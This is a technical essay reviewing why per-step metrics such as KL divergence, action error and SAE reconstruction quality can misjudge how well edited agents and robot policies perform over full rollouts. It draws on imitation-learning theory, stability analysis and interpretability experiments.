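The KL divergence is infinite if the edited agent never takes an action that the original sometimes takes, so it is no help in comparing two deterministic agents. For such agents, let $q$ be the share of rollouts with at least one disagreement, and suppose that the total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and $R$. Rollouts without a disagreement earn the same reward under both agents, and the rest lose at most $R$ each, so the expected loss is at most $Rq$. Both agents follow the same path until they first disagree, so $q$ is the same on the original's rollouts as on the edited agent's, and an open-loop test can measure it.

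In the example with two corridors, the average disagreement $e$ was 0.001 but $q$ was 0.5. In general, $q$ is at most $eT$. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the bound $Rq$ is at most $T^2e$, which is the quadratic bound again. One of the two factors of $T$ appears only because $e$ is an average over steps.

Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use this idea to remove the quadratic dependence from behavior cloning. Their learner minimizes the log loss, the sum of $\log(1/\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t))$ over all recorded actions, which is also how developers train language models. Because the environment terms cancel as before, this amounts to choosing the policy under which the complete recordings are most probable. They measure the remaining error with the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over rollouts,

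$$D_H^2 = \sum_{\tau}\Bigl(\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{\mathbb{P}^{\pi}(\tau)}\Bigr)^2,$$

and prove that a learner copying a deterministic expert loses at most $4R\,D_H^2$. With $n$ recordings and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the distance is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$. The horizon appears in neither formula. A learner that only counts wrong actions gets a guarantee of this kind for $e$ instead of $q$, and the conversion brings back a factor of $T$.

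The result has several conditions:

- One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly.
- The candidates must use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do. Otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the horizon.
- The total reward must stay within a fixed range, as on LIBERO, where a rollout scores 0 or 1. If rewards accumulate at every step, the loss grows linearly.
- The expert must be deterministic. With a stochastic expert, the worst-case loss shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and if rewards accumulate, the number of recordings needed can grow with $T^2$.

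Foster and his coauthors tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and the Atari game BeamRider. They varied the length of the tasks and scaled the rewards to the same total. For a given number of recordings, the imitators' shortfall did not grow as the tasks got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

An edit fitted to activations may not have this guarantee. An SAE uses the same parameters at every step, and inserting it doesn't change how the task is scored. But its training minimizes reconstruction error instead of log loss, and the first condition usually fails too.

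Training the SAE on the log loss would fix only part of this. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert. It constructs problems in which the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, but the log loss selects one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 T$, up to a constant ceiling. With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.001$ and 500 steps, the squared distance of the selected candidate would be about 0.5. Any training objective that sums per-step losses can produce this factor of $T$. Another estimator avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute.

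The inequality between lost reward and $q$ does carry over to edited agents, because it holds for any two deterministic policies, however they were produced. A researcher with recordings of a deterministic original agent can count how many contain a step where the edited agent would act differently, and the success rate cannot fall by more than that share. On long tasks with many close decisions, the share will often be near 100%, and then only rollouts of the edited agent can show how much the success rate falls.

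### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, classify imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the recordings cover the states that the learner will reach. They measure coverage by a number $C$, the largest ratio between how often the learner and the expert visit any state at a given step. If $C$ is finite, the learner's disagreement rate in its own states is at most $C$ times the recorded rate. Substituting this into the bound for recoverable mistakes, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over, gives

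$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\min\bigl(C\,u\,T\,e,\;T^2e\bigr).$$

| Regime | Can the learner represent the expert? | Do the recordings cover the learner's states? | Worst-case loss of behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Approaches 0 with unlimited data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with finite $C$ | $\min(CuTe,\,T^2e)$ |
| Hard | No | No | $T^2e$ |

In the earlier 500-step example, $C$ would have to be at least 20 for the disagreement rate to be 0.1% on the recordings and 2% in the agent's own states. Once $Cu$ exceeds $T$, coverage no longer improves the bound.

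Errors can accumulate even when mistakes can be undone, if the training data doesn't show how to undo them. Spencer and colleagues describe an environment in which one correct action always undoes a mistake. The expert never makes the mistake, so its recordings never show the correction, and behavior cloning can still have a loss of order $T^2e$. DAgger avoids this problem, and its loss is of order $kTe$ if the correction takes $k$ steps.

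A more realistic example is a learner trained on recordings of human driving. Drivers who are braking usually continue to brake, so a learner that can see its own last action may come to rely on it. If it does, it keeps braking after one mistaken touch of the brake, a situation the recordings hardly contain. A language-model agent also reads its own earlier actions at every step.

The paper's experiments cover only the easy regime. Spencer and colleagues ran behavior cloning on standard control tasks with 25 recordings each, and in nearly every case it performed within the expert's margin of variation. On Walker2d, it scored 5,349 and the expert scored 5,496. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the gap was larger (3,353 against 4,186), but both scores varied widely between runs. They struggled to find a standard task on which behavior cloning failed, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy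 to show compounding error. They conjecture that many real problems belong in the Goldilocks regime.

Most internal edits fall outside the easy regime, so coverage matters for them. A language model that samples its tokens gives almost every command some probability, so $C$ is finite for many tasks, but $C$ may be far too large to help. For a robot, two slightly different policies may never pass through exactly the same position, so error growth depends on how the edited policy reacts a small distance from the original's path.

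### A one-dimensional example

Let $x_t$ be the distance in millimeters between an edited robot's gripper and the path the original would have taken. Suppose the arm's own controller removes 10% of any deviation at each step, and the original policy ignores deviations. The edit adds a constant error of 0.1 mm per step. It may also make the policy react to a deviation by moving further in the same direction, by $b$ millimeters for each millimeter it is already off. Then

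$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + 0.1,\qquad \lambda = 0.9 + b.$$

Starting on the path, the deviation after $T$ steps is $0.1(1+\lambda+\dots+\lambda^{T-1})$:

| Steps | $b=0$, $\lambda=0.9$ | $b=0.10$, $\lambda=1$ | $b=0.15$, $\lambda=1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 mm | 1 mm | 1.3 mm |
| 50 | 1.0 mm | 5 mm | 21 mm |
| 100 | 1.0 mm | 10 mm | 261 mm |

Because $x_t$ is zero on the original's path, an open-loop test measures the same action error of 0.1 mm for all three edits. With a multiplier below 1, the deviation never exceeds $0.1/(1-\lambda)$, here 1 mm, however long the task lasts. The deviation grows linearly if the multiplier is exactly 1 and exponentially if it is above 1. For the edit with $\lambda=1.05$, reducing the constant error tenfold delays the same deviation by only about 47 steps. In practice, the growth stops when the arm reaches its limits or the task has failed.

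Control theorists call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance die out. The version used in this literature requires constants $K\ge 1$ and $\rho<1$ such that, for any two starting points and any two sequences of actions,

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert \le K\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t}K\rho^{t-k}\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert.$$

The condition can apply to the environment alone or to the environment together with a policy. In the example, the environment is stable both alone and with the original policy. The edit with $b=0.15$ makes the combination unstable.

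If the edited policy and the environment are stable together, an open-loop score is informative again. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the loss is then at most $\frac{K}{1-\rho}(2+L)$ times the summed action error on the expert's own states. Here $L$ limits how sharply the policy's action changes with the state, and the loss at each step changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in state or action. The factor does not depend on the horizon. But recordings of the original don't show whether the edited policy is stable.

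### How exponential growth arises in a stable environment

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even when the environment is stable, the expert is stable in it, and everything is smooth and deterministic. The learner sees only recordings of the expert and does not know how the environment works. It must also return a "simple" policy, one that is smooth, has no memory, and adds the same random noise, if any, in every state.

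Their construction uses two environments, each with its own expert, and a state with two coordinates. The recordings near the origin vary along only one coordinate, where the two cases look identical. Let $a$ be the learner's reaction to a deviation along the other coordinate. If it copies the expert correctly along the recorded coordinate, each step multiplies a deviation along the unrecorded one by

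$$1+\mu+a \quad\text{in one environment and}\quad -\bigl(1-\tfrac{\mu}{4}\bigr)+a \quad\text{in the other,}$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed number between 0 and ½. These multipliers differ by $2+\tfrac34\mu$. Two numbers more than 2 apart cannot both lie between −1 and 1, so whatever reaction the learner chooses, deviations grow in at least one of the environments. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would fail to match the recordings. The construction also includes a region where the expert's actions are hard to learn exactly, and the resulting small error pushes the learner off along the unrecorded coordinate.

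The loss is then at least of order $1.05^T$ times the action error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If the environment may be unstable and its state has enough dimensions, the factor is $2^T$ for every learner, simple or not. In simulations of the stable construction, a cloned policy's rollouts got worse during training while its error on held-out recordings fell. Random movements did better than every learned policy because the environment damped them.

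The horizon-free guarantee of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* does not help here because it requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner cannot be expected to do this when actions are continuous. From $n$ exact samples of a function whose slope is at most 1, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of the function on average and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere.

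The theorem does not imply that an edited robot policy must fail, because researchers can check how the original policy reacts to displaced inputs. But an edit can change those reactions without affecting the policy's score on the original's path, and the usual fitting procedure does not prevent this.

### Why action chunking and noisy recordings help

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that carrying out movements in long enough chunks prevents exponential error growth if the environment is stable on its own. A faulty reaction can then occur only once per chunk, and the environment shrinks the deviation in between. In the one-dimensional example, if only the first movement of each ten-step chunk contains the faulty reaction, a deviation is multiplied by 1.05 once and by 0.9 nine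 times. This gives a factor of 0.41 per chunk instead of 1.63. Chunks have to be longer when the environment damps deviations more weakly.

For environments without this damping, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's movements in some of the recordings, so the data show how the expert corrects deviations. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Humanoid, this worked about as well as repeatedly asking the expert for corrections, or better. The equivalent for an edited agent is to disturb the original agent while recording it, then compare the original and edited networks on the resulting states. With the gripper displaced by 2 mm, the edit with $b=0.15$ would show an action error of 0.4 mm, compared with 0.1 mm without the displacement.

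Chunking helps in practice, but damping may not be the main reason. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunked policies with delayed policies, which choose a new movement at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On a LIBERO suite of 90 tasks, policies that acted on the current observation succeeded 69% of the time, chunked ones 89%, and delayed ones 94%. Delayed policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so a shorter horizon cannot explain their success. The proposed explanation is that an older observation contains less accumulated error. Human demonstrators also pause and hesitate in ways that the current image alone doesn't predict. On the precise Tool Hang task, however, chunking reached 75% and delay only 52%, so delay does not explain all of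 chunking's benefit.

In their theory, chunked and delayed policies have the same worst-case error growth over $T$ steps, of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$ for a chunk or delay of $k$ steps, compared with $2^T$ for single-step policies. For 100 steps and $k=10$, this reduces the factor from about $10^{30}$ to about $10^{10}$, which is still too large to provide a practical guarantee.

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether robot environments damp small errors. Goyal added a disturbance about the size of the policy's typical action error to one movement, then measured how the deviation changed over the following steps on twelve simulated tasks. At most states, the growth rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than decay. In recordings of three tasks, the median rates correspond to growth by a factor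 of about 1.2 to 1.5 over 24 steps. Growth was usually fastest right after the disturbance, so extending these rates to a whole rollout would overstate how much errors grow. Giving the policy a new observation after every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. These policies were unedited, but the results suggest that neither the environment nor the policy's own feedback can be relied on to remove small errors in an edited policy.

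### Recoverability, stability, coverage and the choice of measure

Zhang and colleagues call stability the continuous counterpart of recoverability, but for edited agents it matters whether the original or the edited agent is in control after a mistake. Recoverability concerns how much a mistake worsens the outcome if the original takes over afterwards. In the one-dimensional example, the original would reduce a 10 mm deviation to 1 mm in 22 steps, whichever edit had caused it, but the deviation would keep growing if the agent with the $b=0.15$ edit stayed in control. A test that returns control to the original measures recoverability and can miss this instability.

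Coverage determines whether recordings can reveal the instability in advance. If they include displaced states, the faulty reaction appears as ordinary action error.

How someone measured the error determines which conclusions recordings of the original can support:

| Measure on the original's rollouts | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Share of steps with a different action, $e$ | Loss of at most $T^2e$, or $CuTe$ with known coverage and recoverability |
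| Share of rollouts with any different action, $q$ | Loss of at most $Rq$, for deterministic agents |
| KL divergence summed over the rollout | Change in any outcome's probability of at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$ |
| Continuous action error | A loss proportional to the summed error, if the edited agent is stable |
| Activation error, such as FVE | Nothing, without knowing how strongly later layers and the environment respond |

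## What can a good per-step score hide?

A good per-step score can mislead even if the edited agent only encounters situations that appear in the recordings. Most scores are averages over mostly easy decisions, so they can hide errors on the hard ones. Scores that compare activations at the place of the edit also don't measure how later layers change the error.

### Easy decisions dominate the average

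Language models find most tokens easy to predict. Once a coding agent has written "import num", almost all the probability is on "py", and only a very destructive edit would change that. Choices between two nearly equal options are rarer and much more fragile. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, explain the difference in terms of logits, the scores that a network gives its options before it converts them into probabilities. Let $z_c$ be the logit of the correct option, $z_w$ that of its strongest competitor, and $m = z_c - z_w$ the margin between them. If quantization adds noise $\eta$ to the margin, with a mean near zero, the probability of an error changes by

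$$\Delta p(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Bigl[\sigma\Bigl(-\frac{m+\eta}{\tau}\Bigr)\Bigr] - \sigma\Bigl(-\frac{m}{\tau}\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ works like a sampling temperature. As it approaches zero, the network always takes the option with the larger logit.

As an example, consider an edit that lowers the margin by 0.5 when there are only two options and $\tau$ is 1. At a near-tie with a margin of 0.2, the original agent gives its first choice a probability of 55%. The edit lowers the margin to −0.3 and that probability to 43%, so an agent that always takes the likelier option switches to the other one. With a margin of 5, the same edit only lowers the probability of the first choice from 99.3% to 98.9%. The KL divergence is 0.031 nats at the near-tie and 0.001 at the confident choice. Over a rollout with 99 confident choices and one near-tie, the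 average divergence is 0.0013 nats and top-choice agreement is 99%, even though the agent chooses differently at the only step where the options were close.

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of a flip falls off very quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin | Original's probability for its first choice | Chance that the first choice changes |
|---|---|---|
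| 0.1 | 52% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 16% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 99.3% | practically zero |

A flip is most likely at a margin of zero, but $\Delta p$ peaks at a small positive margin. At exactly zero, symmetric noise helps as often as it hurts. Where the original agent was slightly wrong, noise sometimes corrects it, and $\Delta p$ is negative. So noise adds errors on balance only if the agent is narrowly right more often than it is narrowly wrong. Two agents with the same error rate before the edit can therefore have very different error rates after it.

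Jang and colleagues developed this account because their quantized agents mostly repeated mistakes that the originals made, but more often. Their logs did not include token probabilities, so the evidence is indirect. They expect pruning and low-rank compression to have similar effects, since these should also add noise with a mean near zero.

Many near-ties don't matter because they are between two phrasings of the same command, and in OpenVLA a change to a neighboring bin moves the arm only slightly. Counting flips can therefore overstate the damage, even though an average can understate it.

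FVE has the same weakness in another form, because it averages over directions in activation space and gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more. Many language models produce "massive activations", extremely large values in a few dimensions and at a few tokens, which put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

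$$1 - \text{FVE} = w_1 u_1 + (1-w_1)\,u_{\text{rest}},$$

where $u_1$ and $u_{\text{rest}}$ are the unexplained fractions along that direction and along all the others. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so $u_{\text{rest}}$ is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this factor was about 890 in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Massive activations can be nearly the same whatever the input, so the neglected directions probably hold most of what distinguishes one input from another.

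The size of the effect varies a lot. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction is only about twice the reported error, and normalizing the activations before training substantially reduces the problem in other collections. Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training SAEs and added it back afterwards, which reduced the error in the remaining directions by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% for the other models they tested. A figure like the 99.9% for OpenVLA's reconstructions is hard to interpret without knowing how the variance is spread across directions.

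### Small errors grow from layer to layer

An error introduced by an edit passes through every later layer of the network. If each layer enlarged the error by 10%, it would grow about 1.2-fold over two layers and 14-fold over 28. An FVE that is high enough for an edit near the output could then be far too low for one near the input.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured how much the choice of layer matters in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer language model. They replaced the activations at one layer at a time with an SAE's reconstruction and compared the edited model's predictions with the original's on short pieces of web text. They also tested the edited models, using only SAE features that had appeared in a calibration set, on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test on which the original scores 63.4%.

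| Layer of the edit | KL divergence (bits) | Top-choice agreement | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.008 | 27.3% |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.000 | 25.2% |
| 12 | 7.70 | 0.147 | 30.6% |
| 16 | 5.93 | 0.181 | 40.3% |
| 20 | 3.87 | 0.362 | 44.1% |
| 24 | 2.96 | 0.466 | 54.1% |
| 28 | 3.06 | 0.496 | 56.2% |
| 30 | 1.11 | 0.670 | 58.2% |

With the edit at layer 4, the model's loss was 15.7 bits per token, compared with 5.3 for the original and 17.0 for guessing uniformly among all tokens. With the edit at layer 30, the model's next-token predictions still differed from the original's a third of the time, but its HellaSwag score fell only five points. In a multiple-choice test, the model compares a few finished answers, so many changes in its next-token predictions don't affect the score. The same changes can affect an agent that writes its own commands, because the tokens it generates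 determine what it does.

Early layers could do worse because their SAEs reconstruct less well or because more layers follow. To separate these explanations, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal sent both the original activation and its reconstruction through the same number of further layers and measured the divergence there. After zero or one further layer, the edits at layers 4 and 8 were already worse than later ones, so the number of remaining layers can't be the whole explanation. Their divergence then rose steeply within another layer or two. In the middle layers, divergence started lower but still grew substantially, and from layer 24 on it started low and stayed nearly flat. So early reconstructions were worse to begin with, and the network also amplified their errors more.

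These SAEs probably performed worse than they could have, because their developers designed them for 192 active features and the experiment allowed only 64, to match the other models in the comparison. The texts were only 32 tokens long. The layer also mattered far less in GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that depth can matter a great deal than of how much damage a typical SAE does.

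### Reconstruction errors are not random noise

The margin account assumes that an edit adds noise with a mean near zero. That is plausible for rounded weights, but SAE errors are more systematic. Wes Gurnee (posting as wesg, 2024) reported early evidence of this in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. For each activation in GPT-2 Small, Gurnee compared the SAE reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original, so the two had equal mean squared error. When substituted for every token in 128-token texts, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points, depending on the layer.

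SAE errors might do more damage than random ones because errors at neighboring tokens point in similar directions and reinforce one another, whereas random errors partly cancel. Gurnee therefore repeated the test with a substitution at a single token. All the divergences were smaller, but the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as the random point at that token and, in every layer but one, at the next. The gap persisted over the tokens that followed. The damage might also have come from the known tendency of SAEs to produce vectors that are too short, but shortening the original activations by the same amount had almost no effect, so the direction of the error mattered.

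The average also hid wide variation between tokens. For individual tokens, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, and many others did far more.

Random points may be too lenient a comparison, as Gurnee acknowledged. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and later layers don't use 500 of them. On average, half of a random error's squared length falls in the unused dimensions, while an SAE's error may lie entirely in the others. If so, the SAE's error would cause about twice the KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small error. This effect would explain the whole factor of 4.5 only if about 78% of the dimensions were unused. Even then, mean squared error would be a poor guide to behavior, since it counts errors in used and unused dimensions equally.

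The result was weaker for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, where the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Logan Riggs tried a variant that matched the angle of the error instead of its length, and found that at one early attention layer the random changes did more damage than the SAE. Later work supports the broader claim that the errors have structure. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 paper by Engels and colleagues showing that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of an SAE's error.

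An SAE may also respond too weakly to some changes in its input. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how far an SAE's features move when the input changes slightly. For some important changes, such as a different number in an otherwise identical text, the features may hardly move. Three standard training objectives did not reduce this unevenness. If an agent has to act differently on two nearly identical observations, a score averaged over ordinary text is unlikely to reveal the problem.

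Over a rollout, systematic errors matter more than random ones of the same size. In the earlier one-dimensional example with a multiplier of exactly 1, a constant error of 0.1 mm per step moves the gripper 10 mm off course in 100 steps. If the error had the same size but a random sign at each step, the typical deviation would be 1 mm, because the typical sum of random errors grows with the square root of the number of steps.

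### Edited activations stay in the cache

In a language model, an edit at one token can affect later tokens even if the text itself stays the same. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When it processes a new token, it compares that token's query vector $q$ with all the earlier keys $k_i$ and takes a weighted average of the values $v_i$:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{D}}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{D}}},$$

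where $D$ is the length of the vectors. To avoid recomputing the keys and values for every new token, the model stores them in the key-value cache.

If a researcher changes a token's activation after layer 10, the token's keys and values change in the layers above. These changed keys and values stay in the cache, where later tokens can attend to them even after the researcher turns the edit off. An edit after the last layer doesn't change the cache and can influence later tokens only through the text the model writes. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that repeating an edit at every token makes these effects accumulate across layers and tokens, so a small change can grow into "oversteering".

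They also showed that editing a single cached position can change a model's accuracy. After the model had read the prompt, they changed the keys and values of one token near the end of the prompt and left everything else alone. This raised the accuracy of the language model Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 74.3% to 79.3%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 68.5% to 67.2%.

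An open-loop test captures this persistence if it applies the edit to every token of a recorded text, but misses it if it edits one token at a time and leaves the rest of the cache unedited. Text length also matters. The Llama experiment used 32 tokens and Gurnee used 128, but an agent's transcript can contain many thousands.

Steering can deteriorate over a long conversation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports results from 20-turn conversations in which the model kept its cache from turn to turn. The researchers measured the share of replies that were both fluent and about the intended concept. With contrastive activation addition, a common method that adds a fixed vector, this share dropped from 36% to 10% as the model fell into repetitive loops. With the best method, it dropped from 93% to 80%. But it also dropped from 91% to 71% with a written instruction,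 which edits no activations, so the cache can't account for all of the decline.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar problem in Llama-3.3-70B. When researchers applied a constant push to counter dismissive behavior, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn nine, an increase that a test of the first reply would have missed. A more selective method remained stable, and when the target was dishonesty, repetition stayed below 5% with every method.

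A persistent edit doesn't always do serious damage. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B away from needless checking by adding a vector at paragraph breaks. The vector had the same magnitude as the activation, and the altered states went into the cache each time. On GSM8K, the model wrote 46% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. The losses were larger on competition problems, where versions of the method tuned for four model sizes lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points. Under full-strength steering, the smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems.

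### The right output from a different computation

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs on its training data without computing them the same way, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods. Such a transcoder may give wrong outputs on other inputs. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note published by Anthropic, Olah (2025) calls a replacement mechanistically faithful if it uses the same mechanism as the original, and gives a small example of one that does not.

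The original in this example computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so one term handles positive inputs and the other negative ones. Olah trained a transcoder to reproduce the outputs with few active features. On random inputs with many zero coordinates, it learned almost exactly these two features for each coordinate.

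Olah then made one input, $p = (1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear about 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a feature for that input,

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b),$$

and adjusted the features for the first three coordinates so that they no longer responded to it. The original does nothing special with $p$. But training rewards the transcoder for using few features, and one feature is cheaper than three. This takes both a repeated input and pressure toward sparsity.

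The new feature gives the right answer on $p$ but responds wrongly to small changes in it. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose no other feature is active nearby. For the input $(1,1,1)$, both networks output $(1,1,1)$. If the third coordinate drops to 0.9, the original outputs $(1,1,0.9)$ and the transcoder outputs $(0.9,0.9,0.9)$. The transcoder gets a perfect score on $p$, however many times the test includes it. The edited robot policy in the one-dimensional example had the same kind of fault. Its error on the original's path was small, but it reacted to deviations in a way that made them grow.

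Olah's suggested remedy compares these reactions directly. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss would be expensive, but multiplying both by random vectors $v$ gives a cheap estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\rVert^2.$$

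In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorized feature, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted. A transcoder might still keep the penalty low with features that have large weights but barely activate. Matching the Jacobians exactly may also be undesirable, because real networks probably store several features in the same neurons, which blurs their Jacobians.

Olah describes the results as very preliminary, and the example does not show how often this happens in language models. Transcoders also have less room to diverge than a replacement for a whole network, because each one must predict the true output of a single layer. Still, agent transcripts repeat the same system prompts and tool descriptions, so a transcoder trained on them could have many opportunities to memorize.

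SAEs reconstruct a layer's activations rather than imitate its computation, but they too can score well with the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the ones that occurred most often. The fourth recovered 43%.

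Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to their random starting point. These versions explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, while the fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Scores this close can't show that training has found the features the model uses.

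A stand-in may also work less well on an agent's inputs. Vitenko's method relies on a network that rebuilds activations from written descriptions of them. The network's FVE was 0.63 on web and chat text, the kind it was trained on, but only 0.30 on the model's own mathematical reasoning.

### Better one-step predictions, no better plans

People often use per-step scores to choose between candidates, such as several SAEs or training checkpoints. A score can do this without predicting the success rate, as long as it ranks the candidates correctly. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) tested such a ranking on world models, which are networks that predict the result of an action. A planner uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before it carries one out. Cheung and He fine-tuned complete models rather than substituting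 activations, but they too compared a one-step score with success over a whole task.

Their world model represents each camera image as a vector and predicts the next image's vector. Distances between these vectors have no obvious meaning, so the researchers trained a decoder to read physical quantities, such as an object's position, from the vectors of real images. They then froze the decoder and applied it to the predicted vectors to measure prediction error in physical terms. To change that error, they trained released models for five more epochs (passes through the data). In a second version of this training, they added an objective that rewarded vectors from which physical quantities were easy to read.

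They compared both versions with the unmodified model in three simulated environments: PushT, where the agent pushes a block; TwoRoom, where it moves through a doorway; and Cube, a three-dimensional manipulation task. They ran each planning evaluation on the same 50 test cases, using three planner seeds for each of three training runs.

| Environment and training | Change in one-step error | Change in planning success, in points (95% interval) |
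|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, continued | −93.1% | −0.7 (−4.2 to +3.1) |
| TwoRoom, added objective | −91.8% | −0.4 (−3.6 to +2.9) |
| PushT, added objective | −42.2% | +3.6 (−0.2 to +7.6) |
| PushT, continued | −39.7% | +4.9 (+1.1 to +8.9) |
| Cube, added objective | −1.0% | +2.0 (−2.2 to +6.0) |
| Cube, continued | −0.3% | +1.1 (−4.7 to +6.7) |

Planning success fell only in the two cases with the largest reductions in error, but both falls are well within the noise. Only one of the six changes in success is clearly different from zero. The added objective made no detectable difference compared with ordinary continued training, so the table effectively shows one intervention in three environments. A percentage reduction in error also means something different in each environment. In Cube, almost all the measured error came from the decoder, and the model's predictions were worse than assuming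 constant velocity.

The comparison within PushT is more informative because the task stays the same. The first epoch reduced the error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four epochs, the error fell by another 11%, in every training run, but planning success hardly changed. Across the 15 checkpoints from the first epoch onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. The correlation would have been clearly negative if lower error had reliably meant better planning.

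The task was still hard enough to show an improvement. Where the training data contained few examples, the original model succeeded only 80% of the time. Success there rose to 89.2% after one epoch and was 87.5% after five.

The correlation is still weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only a 15% range of prediction error and a single evaluation of 50 cases can't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points. The unmodified model's success rate ranged from 84% to 96% on PushT and from 58% to 84% on Cube, depending only on the random seed, so the evaluations could easily have missed a modest benefit from the later epochs. With the starting checkpoint included, the correlation was −0.88, almost entirely because of the improvement in the first epoch. The PushT results are thus consistent with a score that distinguishes a poor model from a good one but can't rank several good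 ones.

All the models had the same 15-million-parameter architecture and used the same planner. Cheung and He did not establish why the two measures diverged. Small errors may compound when the planner chains predictions together, or the planner may need accurate predictions in states that are rare in the test data. Cheung and He suggest measuring prediction error over several steps, using each prediction as the input to the next.

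## What happens when a robot policy runs on sparse-autoencoder reconstructions?

When Jin and colleagues replaced activations in two robot policies with SAE reconstructions, one policy stopped completing tasks and the other carried on as before. They trained SAEs on OpenVLA and on both parts of $\pi_{0.5}$: PaliGemma, the vision-language model that reads the camera images and the instruction, and the action expert, which turns that information into movements. They replaced one layer's activations at a time for the whole of each rollout, with ten rollouts per task, or 400 per layer.

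| Part of the policy | Layer | FVE | Hooked success rate | Success without the edit |
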